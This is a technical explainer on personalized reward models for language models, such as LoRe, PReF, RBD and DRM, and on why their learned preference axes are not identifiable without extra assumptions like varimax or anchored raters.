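The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues uses the same weighted sum but doesn't restrict the weights. They took Gemma 1.1, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, and replaced its final layer with one output per dimension. They trained the entire network together with a table of rater weights, so the embeddings could change to reflect how raters differ. Each comparison needs a code for the rater who made it, but the code can be anonymous.

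Barreto and colleagues recommend limiting the number of dimensions, or adding a penalty, so that the network has to learn features that raters have in common. If there were as many dimensions as raters, the fit could give each rater a private dimension, with a weight of one on it and zero on all the others. The result would be a collection of separate reward models that would not help predict a new user's preferences. Adapting to a new user is logistic regression on frozen features, as in PReF.

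### Opposite tastes and negative weights

Suppose a basis has a single dimension that measures length, and that Ana likes long answers while Ben likes short ones. LoRe requires each person's weights to add up to 1, so Ana and Ben both have a weight of 1 on that dimension and get identical rewards for every response. A LoRe model with one dimension is therefore an ordinary reward model shared by everyone, and it can't even represent one person caring about length more than another does.

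If weights can be negative, one dimension is enough to represent opposite preferences about length. Ana can have a weight of 0.8 and Ben a weight of −0.8, so that he ranks responses by length in the reverse of her order.

LoRe can achieve the same with a second dimension that rewards brevity. If v is the direction for length, the basis contains v and −v. A person with weight a on the first has 1 − a on the second, and their reward is

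a·v + (1 − a)·(−v) = (2a − 1)·v

With a = 0.9, (2a − 1)v is 0.8v, and with a = 0.1 it is −0.8v. Eldagla and colleagues give this as the reason LoRe needed two dimensions to match their one-dimensional model. Because 2a − 1 always lies between −1 and 1, the two basis directions have to be longer to represent stronger tastes.

It might seem that LoRe needs twice as many dimensions as a model with signed weights, but one extra dimension is enough in total. Take correctness and verbosity as two signed dimensions, and plot each person as a point whose coordinates are their two weights. LoRe can represent everyone inside a triangle if its three basis rewards are the corners. One such triangle has corners at (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), where the first number is the weight on correctness and the second is the weight on verbosity. Ben's weights were 0.5 and −0.8. In LoRe he becomes a blend of 50%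 of the first corner, 5% of the second and 45% of the third:

correctness: 0.50 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.5

verbosity: 0.05 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.8

The predictions are the same as before, but Ben's profile is harder to read. His largest weights are on a reward for correct answers and on a reward for answers that are short and wrong. We have to add up the contributions to see that he wants correct answers and dislikes long ones. So nonnegative weights barely limit what a basis can express, but they can make a person's dislikes hard to see.

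### Splitting the shared part from the personal part

In all these models, a rater's weights mix the tastes that everybody has with the tastes that set this rater apart. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), from Eldagla and colleagues, separates them:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is the per-user deviation. Applied to the basis, w̄ gives the population direction, a single direction in the embedding space that represents what raters have in common. Both parts can have negative entries. For Ana and Ben, with everyone else left out, the split would look like this:

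| | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Ana's deviation | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Ben's deviation | −0.25 | −0.50 |

Adding the shared row to Ana's deviation gives her original weights of 1.0 and 0.2, and adding it to Ben's gives his, 0.5 and −0.8.

The choices can't determine this split. We could add 0.1 to a shared weight and subtract 0.1 from everybody's deviation, and no prediction would change. RBD settles the matter with two penalties:

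λ_pop × (size of the population direction)² + λ_δ × average of (size of a rater's deviation)²

In one set of fits, the penalty weight was 0.01 on the shared part (λ_pop) and 10 on the deviations (λ_δ). Storing a common taste once in the shared part therefore adds a much smaller penalty than repeating it in every deviation, so the shared part ends up close to the average rater. A deviation has to improve the predictions for its rater enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

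Here "size" means the length of the resulting direction in the embedding space, not the size of the weights. A fit can lower PReF's penalty without changing any prediction by shrinking the weights and enlarging the scores. RBD avoids this weakness because such a change doesn't alter the direction or its length, so the penalty stays the same.

The penalties also determine what each model predicts for a user who has not yet made any choices. PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, and with all weights at zero every response gets the same reward, so the model predicts that the user is indifferent between any two answers. RBD's penalty pulls the deviation towards zero, so its estimate for a new user starts at the population's tastes and moves away from them only if the user's choices justify it. This is usually the more sensible starting point, since most people prefer a correct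 answer to a wrong one.

RBD fits the basis, the shared weights and all the deviations together, on frozen embeddings like those in LoRe. It pools all comparisons, so raters who made more of them have more influence on the basis. After fitting, developers can set every deviation to zero, which leaves a single reward model for everyone. They can then compare this model with the full one to measure how much the personal part contributes.

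### Directions found without knowing who chose

The Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) that Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, introduced need no information about raters. Their training data was a mixture of 550,000 comparisons from several datasets, some labeled by humans and some by GPT models. For each comparison they computed

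z = embedding of the chosen response − embedding of the rejected response

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which the data points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. It returns as many directions as the embedding has entries, which was 2,048 or 4,096 in the reward models they used. They kept the top 100 as the dimensions of the basis.

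To adapt to a new user, the method tests each direction separately on a few of that user's choices, using the same kind of loss as LoRe. It turns the losses into positive weights that add up to one:

weight of direction i = e^(−loss of i) / sum of e^(−loss) over all directions

Under this rule, a direction that predicts the user's choices perfectly gets only twice the weight of one that gives every pair a gap of zero, because their losses are 0 and 0.69. The rule works mainly by reducing the weight of directions that make confident mistakes. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is the good one, so Luo and colleagues note that both a direction and its opposite have to be considered. LoRe needs a dimension for brevity as well as one for length for the same reason.

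A basis found in this way hardly depends on what people chose. PCA works from the average of zzᵀ, a table that contains the product of every two entries of z. If the rater had picked the other response, z would become −z, and

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ

because the two minus signs cancel. With z = (1, 2), the products are 1, 2 and 4, and with z = (−1, −2) they are 1, 2 and 4 again. We could swap chosen and rejected in any number of comparisons, or decide all of them by tossing a coin, and the average of zzᵀ would stay the same.

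The choices can enter only through centring, the step in which PCA subtracts the average of z from every data point. After centring, the spread is

E[zzᵀ] − μμᵀ

where E means the average over comparisons and μ is the average of z. Unlike the first term, μ does depend on the choices, since it points from what people reject towards what they choose. But centring subtracts it. Imagine that the two responses in every pair differ by 2 units of length:

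| Share of choices for the longer response | Average of z | Spread after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.00 |

The one step that uses people's choices removes part of what they agree on. For example, the more raters agree about length, the less spread remains along that direction, and the lower PCA ranks it. If everyone always picked the longer response, length would not appear in PCA's list.

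Luo and colleagues motivate PCA by an approximation, which they describe as a connection and not an equivalence. They assume that the differences have an average of zero and argue that the best reward direction w then approximately satisfies

c Σ w = 2λw

where Σ is the spread of the differences, λ is a positive penalty and c is a constant. This is the equation that PCA solves, provided that c is positive. But c comes from the slope of the logistic function and works out to −1/4. Since Σ can't produce a negative spread in any direction, the only solution is w = 0, which is no direction at all. There is a simple reason for this. Once the average difference is zero, the data no longer favor either end of any direction, and no linear reward can improve on predicting 50% for every pair.

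DRM's axes therefore describe mainly how responses differ rather than how people differ. If many pairs compare a bulleted list with plain prose, layout will be a leading axis even if raters don't care about it. If a passing mention of religion divides raters sharply but changes the embedding only slightly, it may not be among the top 100 axes. The basis can still be useful because people often have opinions about the large differences between responses. Preferences also enter at other stages. Two of the three models that supplied embeddings were reward models already trained on choices, and a new user's choices set the weights.

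### Ideal points and encoded users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each person an ideal point in a learned space and predicts that the person prefers whichever response lies closer to it. This can represent a preference for medium-length answers. If someone's ideal is 200 words, answers of 100 and 300 words are equally good, and one of 200 words is better than either.

An ideal point is nevertheless closer to a weighted sum than it looks. If s is the length of a response and a is the person's ideal length, closeness can be written as

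−(s − a)² = 2a·s − s² − a²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them. This leaves a weighted sum of two dimensions: s, with a personal weight of 2a, and −s², with a weight of 1 for everybody. The same algebra works with more dimensions, so an ideal-point model is a weighted sum with one extra dimension, on which everyone has the same weight.

PAL learns a small set of prototype points and represents each person's ideal point as a blend of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. A second version, PAL-B, replaces the points with functions of the prompt, so that a person's ideal answer to a medical question can differ from their ideal poem. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula, in which each prototype supplies one dimension. In both versions of PAL, training starts from random values and updates the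 prototypes, the learned space and the weights together. For a new user, only the weights need fitting, and Chen and colleagues suggest the average of existing users' weights as a first guess.

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from 2024, departs further from the weighted sum. As Bose and colleagues describe it, one neural network (the encoder) turns a person's past comparisons into a vector that represents the person. A second network takes this vector and the embedding of a response and outputs the reward. Training adds noise to the person's vector so that the second network learns to give sensible rewards for vectors that don't exactly match those it was trained on.

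VPL needs no fitting for a new user, since the encoder produces their vector. But that vector doesn't weight a shared list of scores. Raising one entry of Ben's vector may increase the reward of some responses and lower that of others, depending on the remaining entries, so we can't read the entry as how much he cares about something.

### What data each method needs

Many preference datasets record only which response won. That is enough for DRM, but the other methods also need a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

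| Method | Rater codes needed | Several raters per pair needed | Personal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Yes | Yes, for the starting point | Weights of either sign |
| LoRe | Yes | No | Nonnegative weights that add up to one |
| Reward-feature model | Yes | No | Weights of either sign |
| RBD | Yes | No | Deviations of either sign from shared weights |
| DRM | No | No | Positive weights that add up to one |
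| PAL | Yes | No | Nonnegative weights that add up to one |
| VPL | Yes | No | A vector computed by a network |

PReF needs different raters to judge some of the same pairs because its SVD finds similarities in their answers. If no two raters judged the same pair and blanks count as zeros, each column contains only one person's answer, so there are no shared answers to compare. The SVD then returns patterns that each consist of one rater, starting with the rater who has the most 1s in their row.

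PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, based on their survey answers. For each of 2,262 prompts, they drew 50 participants and simulated each one's choice between two responses. This produced about 110,000 choices and filled 3% of the table. The resulting dimensions describe the preferences GPT-4o simulated, which may differ from the participants' own.

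The remaining methods can work without overlap because φ connects different pairs. If one rater prefers a short answer about vaccines and another prefers a short poem, both choices can contribute to a dimension for brevity. Overlap still helps, because without it the model can confuse differences between raters with differences between the responses they saw. Eldagla and colleagues had to avoid this confusion when they built artificial raters to test RBD. If each artificial rater had judged only responses written for them, a single direction representing whether a response suits its intended reader could have predicted everyone's choices, and the test would not have measured personal tastes. So they had all the raters judge the same pool of 1,200 responses, 20 for each of 60 prompts.

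With a fixed budget, developers also have to choose between many raters and many comparisons per rater. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population. For m raters who make n comparisons each, the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of

W/(m × n) + B/m

W measures how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Suppose the raters make 1,000 comparisons in total. With 10 raters, the terms are W/1,000 and B/10. With 1,000 raters who make one comparison each, the first term is the same and the second falls to B/1,000. The bound is therefore lowest with as many raters as possible. If the group of raters is fixed, some error remains however many comparisons they make.

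However, one comparison is far too little to determine eight personal weights, and the bound applies to a model whose weights have already been found. In LoRe's experiment on PRISM, each rater supplied fewer than four training comparisons on average. Many different sets of weights fit so few choices equally well, so the set a rater is given depends largely on the penalty or restriction placed on the weights.

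## Why can the axes of a learned basis not be read off directly?

More choices from each rater would determine that rater's weights on a given basis but not the basis itself, because other axes with matching weights give the same rewards, as they did for Ana's two vaccine answers. So "Ben dislikes factor 2" can be true of the axes that one training run returned and false of other axes that predict every choice equally well.

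### The same rewards on different axes

We can write the basis as V, a table with one column per dimension. In LoRe and RBD, each column is a direction in the embedding space. If e is the embedding of a prompt and response, user u's reward is

r_u = e · (V w_u)

Now take any invertible matrix R, which is a square table of numbers whose effect another table, R⁻¹, can undo. Replace V by VR and every user's weights w_u by R⁻¹w_u. The direction that scores responses for user u becomes

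(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V(RR⁻¹)w_u = V w_u

This is the direction we started with, so every user's reward for every response stays the same. Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. both state this result for their own methods. PReF learns its scores with a neural network instead of fixed directions, but the network ends in a linear layer that can absorb R. With eight dimensions, R has 64 entries, so people's choices leave 64 numbers undetermined.

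Suppose two responses differ by 2 on factor 1 and by 1 on factor 2. User A's profile has weights (1, 0) on these factors, and user B's has weights (0, 1). We can rotate both axes by 45 degrees, or keep factor 1 and replace factor 2 with the sum of the two factors.

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45° | Factor 2 replaced by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between responses | (2, 1) | (2.12, −0.71) | (2, 3) |
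| A's weights | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) |
| B's weights | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 1) |
| A's reward difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B's reward difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the original axes, A cares only about factor 1. On the turned axes, A cares equally about both factors but dislikes factor 2. B is indifferent to factor 1 in the first model, likes it in the second and dislikes it in the third. All three models give A an 88% chance of choosing the first response and B a 73% chance, and their predictions would match for any other pair of responses too.

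Even a single dimension has this problem, because R can then be −1. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns one reward and a trust score for each expert, which is negative for an expert who systematically picks the worse option. If we flip the signs of the reward and every trust score, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the choices which experts are reliable, and which version training returns depends on the reward's starting values.

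### What survives a change of axes

Some quantities don't depend on R, and for most questions about a model there is one that will do.

| Question | Depends on the axes | Does not depend on the axes |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model reward? | A single dimension | The span |
| What do people have in common? | The shared weights | The population direction |
| What does Ben want? | His weight on factor 2 | His full reward direction |
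| How alike are Ana and Ben? | The similarity of their weights | The similarity of their full directions |
| Does the model reward formality? | One dimension's similarity to formality | The population direction's similarity to formality |

Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only population directions and full user directions. The population direction does not depend on the axes, but it still depends on the penalties that separate it from the deviations.

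The usual measure of similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Without changing a prediction, a suitable R can give a column's cosine with a concept any value within limits set by the angle between the concept and the span. Eldagla and colleagues make this claim without the limits. If formality lies at 60 degrees to the span of a basis with several dimensions, one choice of axes gives factor 1 a cosine of 0.5 with formality, another gives it −0.5, and others give every value in between. The maximum of 0.5 is the same for every choice of axes, so an auditor can still use it to find out how well the basis could express a taste for formality.

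Comparisons between people are just as easy to get wrong. Ana's weights on correctness and verbosity were 1.0 and 0.2, and Ben's were 0.5 and −0.8, which gives a cosine of 0.35. If we divide all the verbosity scores by three and multiply the verbosity weights by three, the cosine becomes −0.33. If we do this to correctness instead, it becomes 0.85. Neither change affects their rewards, but the first makes Ana and Ben look rather opposed and the second makes them look very similar. A developer who groups users by the similarity of their fitted weights could get quite different groups from the same model, depending on the scaling.

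Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed the same effect in recommendation systems. They simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five clusters, then fitted a model with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable ways of rescaling the dimensions gave very different similarities between the items. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one rescaling makes every item similar only to itself.

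### What penalties settle

Most methods penalize the size of the weights or rewards, but this penalty may not single out one set of axes.

PReF penalizes the squared length of each user's weights. For user A, this is 1² + 0² = 1 on the original axes and 0.71² + 0.71² = 1 on the turned ones, apart from rounding. Turning the axes never changes a length, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. The penalty does change when we replace factor 2 with the sum, because the squared length of B's weights goes from 1 to 2. It can therefore rule out some slanted or stretched axes, but it can't choose among rotations. It also allows small weights with large scores.

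A second penalty on the scores would close that gap. Steck and colleagues show that if training penalizes the two sets of numbers separately, only rotations remain. They call these rotations irrelevant, which is true for their purpose because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the cosines. But the rotations are the obstacle to naming the axes, because each one gives a different set of axes.

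*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) proposes another remedy for rescaling: fixing every vector's length at one. This also leaves rotations unconstrained. In a reward model it would have a further drawback, because someone with weak preferences and someone with strong ones would need weights of the same length.

RBD's penalty allows even more choices of basis. It depends on the length of the population direction, Vw̄, and of each user's deviation, Vδ_u. Neither vector changes when we insert R, so every invertible R gives the same penalty as well as the same predictions. This invariance prevents a fit from lowering the penalty by rescaling, but it also means that RBD's raw columns have no meaning individually.

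Constraints on the population of raters don't remove rotations either. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models in which a person's hidden traits determine their yes-or-no answers to many questions. A rater's choices within pairs of responses have the same structure. Cui and Xu require each trait to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across people, and to be uncorrelated with the other traits. Every rotation of the traits still fits equally well, so they compare fits using a distance that ignores rotation. They also find a second ambiguity when the distribution of traits in the population is unknown. It shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of questions, but adding questions doesn't reduce the freedom to rotate.

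Another idea is to let people say more than "A" or "B". *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also lets an expert call two options equivalent, or incomparable because each is better on a different objective. When there are two objectives, these answers determine both, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict, but with three or more, infinitely many rotations still fit the answers.

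The axes can't be read off directly because, in Drago and colleagues' model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of an option's leads and on how unequal they are. Suppose one option leads by 3 on speed and ties on safety and comfort. Its leads of (3, 0, 0) have a sum of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. An option with leads of (−1, 2, 2) has the same sum and standard deviation, so the expert would give each answer with the same probability, even though this option is slower, safer and more comfortable. The model has only one expert, so the ambiguity doesn't come from differences between people.

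### What principal components settle

Principal component analysis, which DRM uses, does pick out particular axes. If we rotate the cloud of data points, the components rotate with it, so they don't depend on the axes we used to describe the data.

Principal components depend on the shape of the data, which changes when the axes are rescaled or slanted. R would therefore affect the principal components of users' raw weights. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by applying the method to users' deviations as directions in the embedding space, where R has no effect. They then add a further rotation called varimax.

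The components are also unique only if the cloud's spread differs along each of them. A round cloud, for example, has no longest axis. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 samples from a round two-dimensional distribution, and the first component pointed in a different direction each time, with no direction favored. Real data almost never have two exactly equal spreads, so the software always returns a definite answer, and people tend to interpret it.

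Szwagier and Pennec derived a rule for how far apart two neighboring spreads (eigenvalues) must be to be treated as distinct. It assumes bell-shaped data and uses a standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters. With 1,000 samples, two spreads count as equal under this rule if they differ by less than 21%. Almost all the classical datasets they examined had at least one pair below the rule's threshold. In such cases, they recommend interpreting the plane or larger space that the components span together.

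What counts as a sample depends on the method. If we look for the main axes along which people differ, each rater is one sample. Eldagla and colleagues' main experiments on Community Alignment used 200 raters, for which the formula gives a threshold of about 37%. In DRM, each sample is a difference between responses, and having 550,000 of them lowers the threshold to about 1.4%. DRM's leading components are probably well determined, but later ones may not be. If the spread of each component were inversely proportional to its rank, components from about the 72nd onwards would be too close to their neighbors to separate, and DRM keeps 100.

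The sign of a component is arbitrary, so "likes factor 3" and "dislikes factor 3" can describe the same person. The order can also mislead. Software lists components by how much the data vary along them, and a reader may take the first for what people care about most. Luo and colleagues call DRM's first component the most informative, and it had the highest overall accuracy on their benchmarks. But a benchmark average mostly reflects qualities that people agree are good. With the smaller of their two reward models, the tenth component did best on a test of humor, at 96%. DRM's components also mainly reflect how responses differ, so their order is weak evidence of what people care about.

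The order of PReF's components can mislead in the same way. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 84 users, one for each way to choose two of seven attributes and a side on each, such as a liking for short answers and formal ones. Every attribute therefore mattered to 24 users, with 12 on each side, and no attribute divided the population more than another. Yet they found components that explained different amounts of variance, and ordered them by that amount. The differences must come from the responses, the simulated judgments or the fit.

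### Do named attributes avoid the problem?

Labels fix the scores, so R can no longer be chosen freely. A person's weights then have a single best value if the differences between the compared responses span every dimension, which is the usual condition given by Drago and colleagues. The condition isn't met if two attributes always rise and fall together. If they nearly always do, it is technically met, but very different weights can still predict almost equally well.

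Suppose a user judges many pairs like the first two below and one like the third. We compare three sets of weights on helpfulness and correctness as possible explanations for the user's choices.

| | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in correctness | Reward with weights (1, 0) | Reward with weights (0, 1) | Reward with weights (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
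| Pair 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pair 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| New pair | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −7 |

The three models make identical predictions on the first two pairs. On the third, all three predict that the first response will win, with probabilities of 88%, 73% and 98%, so observing one choice hardly separates them. Yet the first model describes someone who cares only about helpfulness, the second someone who cares only about correctness, and the third someone who apparently dislikes correct answers. On a new pair where one response is more helpful and the other is more correct, the predicted chances that the first response wins are 27%, 88% and 0.1%.

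In linear regression, the amount of data needed to estimate a weight to a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. Logistic regression behaves similarly. NVIDIA measured a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. If differences between responses are correlated this strongly, a developer would need about 8.6 times as many comparisons as for uncorrelated attributes.

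Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain the instability by counting the pairs on which two attributes disagree about the winner. Under a bell-shaped distribution, the share is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Two attributes favor different options in 50% of pairs if they are unrelated, and in 14% if their correlation is 0.9. If people's choices were perfectly consistent, only those pairs could show how someone trades one attribute off against the other.

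They then tested what happens when the correlation breaks. They took responses that already had scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and chose the preferred response in every comparison using a reward weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following. From these they built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, with different correlations between the attributes, and trained an ordinary reward model on the text alone. They tested it separately on new pairs like those in training and on only those pairs where one response scored higher on truthfulness and the other on instruction-following.

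| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy where the attributes disagree | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Even without any correlation in training, accuracy was nearly 5 points lower on pairs with conflicting attributes. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap grew to almost 10 points, so roughly half of it comes from the correlation. Accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than 2 points, so an ordinary held-out test would barely reveal the problem. The natural correlation between these two attributes in the full dataset, UltraFeedback, is 0.63. The model had no access to the attribute scores, so the experiment shows the effect on predictions, not on a table of named weights.

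*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares importance rankings across models that differ only in their random seed, using 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, mostly unrelated to language models. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the ranking in more than 10% of the models. The models were ensembles of decision trees, whose training involves chance. A weighted sum of fixed scores has one best fit, so its ranking wouldn't change with the seed, but it could well change with a new sample of raters.

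Attributes with different names can overlap heavily, even in a long list. Eldagla and colleagues built directions for eleven named concepts, including helpfulness, factuality, safety and creativity, and computed their effective rank, which would be 11 if the directions were all at right angles and 1 if they coincided. It was 3.48. The directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, so a model that gave a person separate weights on the two would split one preference between them almost at random.

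Better data can help separate attributes that usually occur together, though it can't resolve a free rotation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. Developers also need enough choices from each person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants using features computed from the text, such as length and formatting. People showed stable differences in how much weight they gave several of these features, especially length. But with a median of six conversations per person, the individual weights were poorly estimated, even though the axes were clearly defined from the start.

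Overlap also affects the population direction, which no choice of R can change. Eldagla and colleagues fitted this direction to 941 raters from Community Alignment. Ten runs with different starting values gave nearly the same vector, with an average cosine of 0.9999 once training had fully converged. But when they split the raters into two halves and fitted each separately, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.37. The scores from the two directions still had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the direction fitted to that other half. An auditor who compared only the vectors would conclude that the two groups wanted different things, although the two models score responses almost alike.

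## What can fix the axes of a learned basis?

People's choices do not determine the axes of a learned basis, so something else has to fix them. Psychologists, political scientists and economists faced this problem decades before reward models existed, and their solutions also apply to learned bases. Each solution depends on an assumption that may not hold for people who rate chatbot answers.

### Varimax and the shape of the crowd

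Psychologists who give many tests to many people try to explain the scores by a few underlying abilities, and they too can rotate those abilities without changing the fit. Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many entries as possible at zero in the table relating tests to abilities. Analysts did this by eye, on graphs, until computers made a formula practical. The most popular formula is varimax, which Kaiser (1958) set out in detail in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*.

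Varimax squares every entry in the table, takes the variance of the squares within each column and adds up the variances. It picks the rotation with the largest total. The total is high when each column has a few large entries and many near zero. Users A and B from the rotation example had weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the squares in each column have a variance of 0.25 and the total is 0.5. On the axes turned by 45 degrees, every squared weight is 0.5 and the total is zero, so varimax returns the original axes.

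A rotation can produce a tidy table without finding the true factors. Kaiser thought a rotation should be judged mainly by whether its factors stay the same when researchers add or drop tests, and he proved that varimax meets this standard when the tests form two pure clusters. A later commentary in Psychometrika points out that the proof doesn't extend to more clusters. Even with two clusters, the proof gives no reason to prefer varimax, because *minimizing* the total that varimax maximizes would also meet the standard.

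Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, found a better justification. Suppose raters' weights on two dimensions are independent and follow the same normal distribution centred on zero. The chance of finding a rater at the point (x, y) is then proportional to

e^(−x²/2) × e^(−y²/2) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2)

If the raters' scores on each dimension are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a plot of the raters is a round cloud. It looks the same however we turn the axes, so no amount of data could show where they belong. Rohe and Zeng's argument rests on a theorem by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell that the normal distribution is the only one with this property when the dimensions are independent. Any other distribution of independent dimensions leaves some trace of the axes. If most people are indifferent to most things and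 a few care strongly about one of them, the plot shows streaks running out from the centre along the axes.

The relevant measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavier tails. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the true axes, apart from their order and signs, if four conditions hold:

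- The raters are independent draws from one population.
- Each rater's weights on different dimensions are independent of each other.
- The weights have the same variance on every dimension, which rescaling can always arrange.
- The kurtosis on every dimension is above 3.

They also prove that a weight has a kurtosis above 3 if it is exactly zero for more than five-sixths of people but not for everyone. When Thurstone looked for zeros, he was therefore unknowingly checking the condition that makes the axes recoverable.

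We can work out what varimax does to two independent dimensions under three distributions of weights.

| Weights on each dimension | Kurtosis on the true axes | Kurtosis on axes turned by 45° | Varimax picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for 80% of raters, +1 for 10%, −1 for 10% | 5 | 4 | The true axes |
| Normal | 3 | 3 | Any axes |
| +1 for half of raters, −1 for the other half | 1 | 2 | The turned axes |

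The last row is a serious problem for preference data. Varimax suits a population in which each question matters to a minority. If everybody instead has strong views on both length and formality, and the population splits evenly on each, varimax returns the axes furthest from those two issues, each an equal mixture of length and formality. Minimizing the criterion would recover the two issues, but a developer would have to know beforehand that tastes were polarized.

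It also needs enough raters. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that the number of observations has to grow at least with the square of the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions from four to eight takes about four times as many raters. The required number also rises as kurtosis approaches 3, and noise moves kurtosis closer to 3. If half the variance in raters' fitted weights is normally distributed estimation error, which is optimistic when each person has made a handful of choices, a true kurtosis of 5 is measured as 3.5. Under Han and Zhang's formula, the number of raters known to be sufficient then rises by a factor of roughly four to sixteen.

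Developers can check part of this before they trust the result. Thurstone advised plotting every pair of factors and looking for streaks, and he warned that if the points spread evenly inside a circle, no placement of the axes would be convincing. Rohe and Zeng plotted 300,000 *New York Times* articles this way, with words in place of test questions. The streaks were clear and varimax lined them up with the axes, but plots from 200 raters are unlikely to be that clean.

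Independence is harder to check. People who like long answers may also like formal ones, in which case the true axes are not at right angles in the cloud of raters. Cui and Xu mention oblique rotations, which allow correlated traits, but they present rotation methods as ways to choose a simpler description from many equivalent ones. That is the right way to view varimax when Rohe and Zeng's conditions are in doubt. A 2023 follow-up, *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, finds the axes one at a time but still assumes independent, heavy-tailed factors.

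Kaiser preferred varimax to an older method, quartimax, because quartimax tends to produce a general factor on which every test has a large entry. With preferences, a general factor may well be real, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. Applying varimax to a reward model's raw weights can split this shared preference across several factors. Subtracting the average weights first avoids that. The method of Eldagla and colleagues already separates a shared part from each rater's deviation, so a developer could rotate only the deviations.

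### Known points

Political scientists estimate legislators' positions from their votes. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) uses a model in which each legislator has a position, each bill has a direction, and the chance of a yes vote depends on the product of the two minus a threshold for the bill. The positions correspond to raters' weights, and the same invertible matrix can change them without changing any prediction.

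Their remedy is to fix the positions of a few well-known people in advance. With one dimension, they suggest putting Senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and Senator Jesse Helms at +1. Everyone else's position can then be interpreted relative to those two. Requiring positions to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one would also fix the scale, but it would leave left and right interchangeable.

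Clinton and colleagues report a result by Rivers that a model with d dimensions needs d(d + 1) such restrictions. Researchers can supply them by fixing all d coordinates of d + 1 legislators, so two dimensions take three legislators and eight would take nine. The model needs d² restrictions because the invertible matrix has d² entries, and another d because the whole map can shift along each dimension, which the bills' thresholds can absorb.

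A reward model that compares two responses has no threshold for each pair, so it has no shift to remove. Setting the weights of d raters is therefore enough to fix the axes of a d-dimensional basis, provided that none of their weight vectors is a linear combination of the others. For a basis of eight dimensions, setting eight weights for each of eight raters determines exactly the 64 numbers that the raters' choices leave undetermined.

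Those raters would be harder to choose than legislators. People who followed American politics knew roughly where Kennedy and Helms stood, but raters in a preference dataset are identified only by anonymous codes. Legislators also leave a longer record. The House data that Clinton and colleagues analyzed contain about 1,000 votes per member. In the sample of Community Alignment that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median rater had 225 pairs, even after they excluded anyone with fewer than 50. If an axis depends on a few people's positions, any error in estimating those positions also affects the axis.

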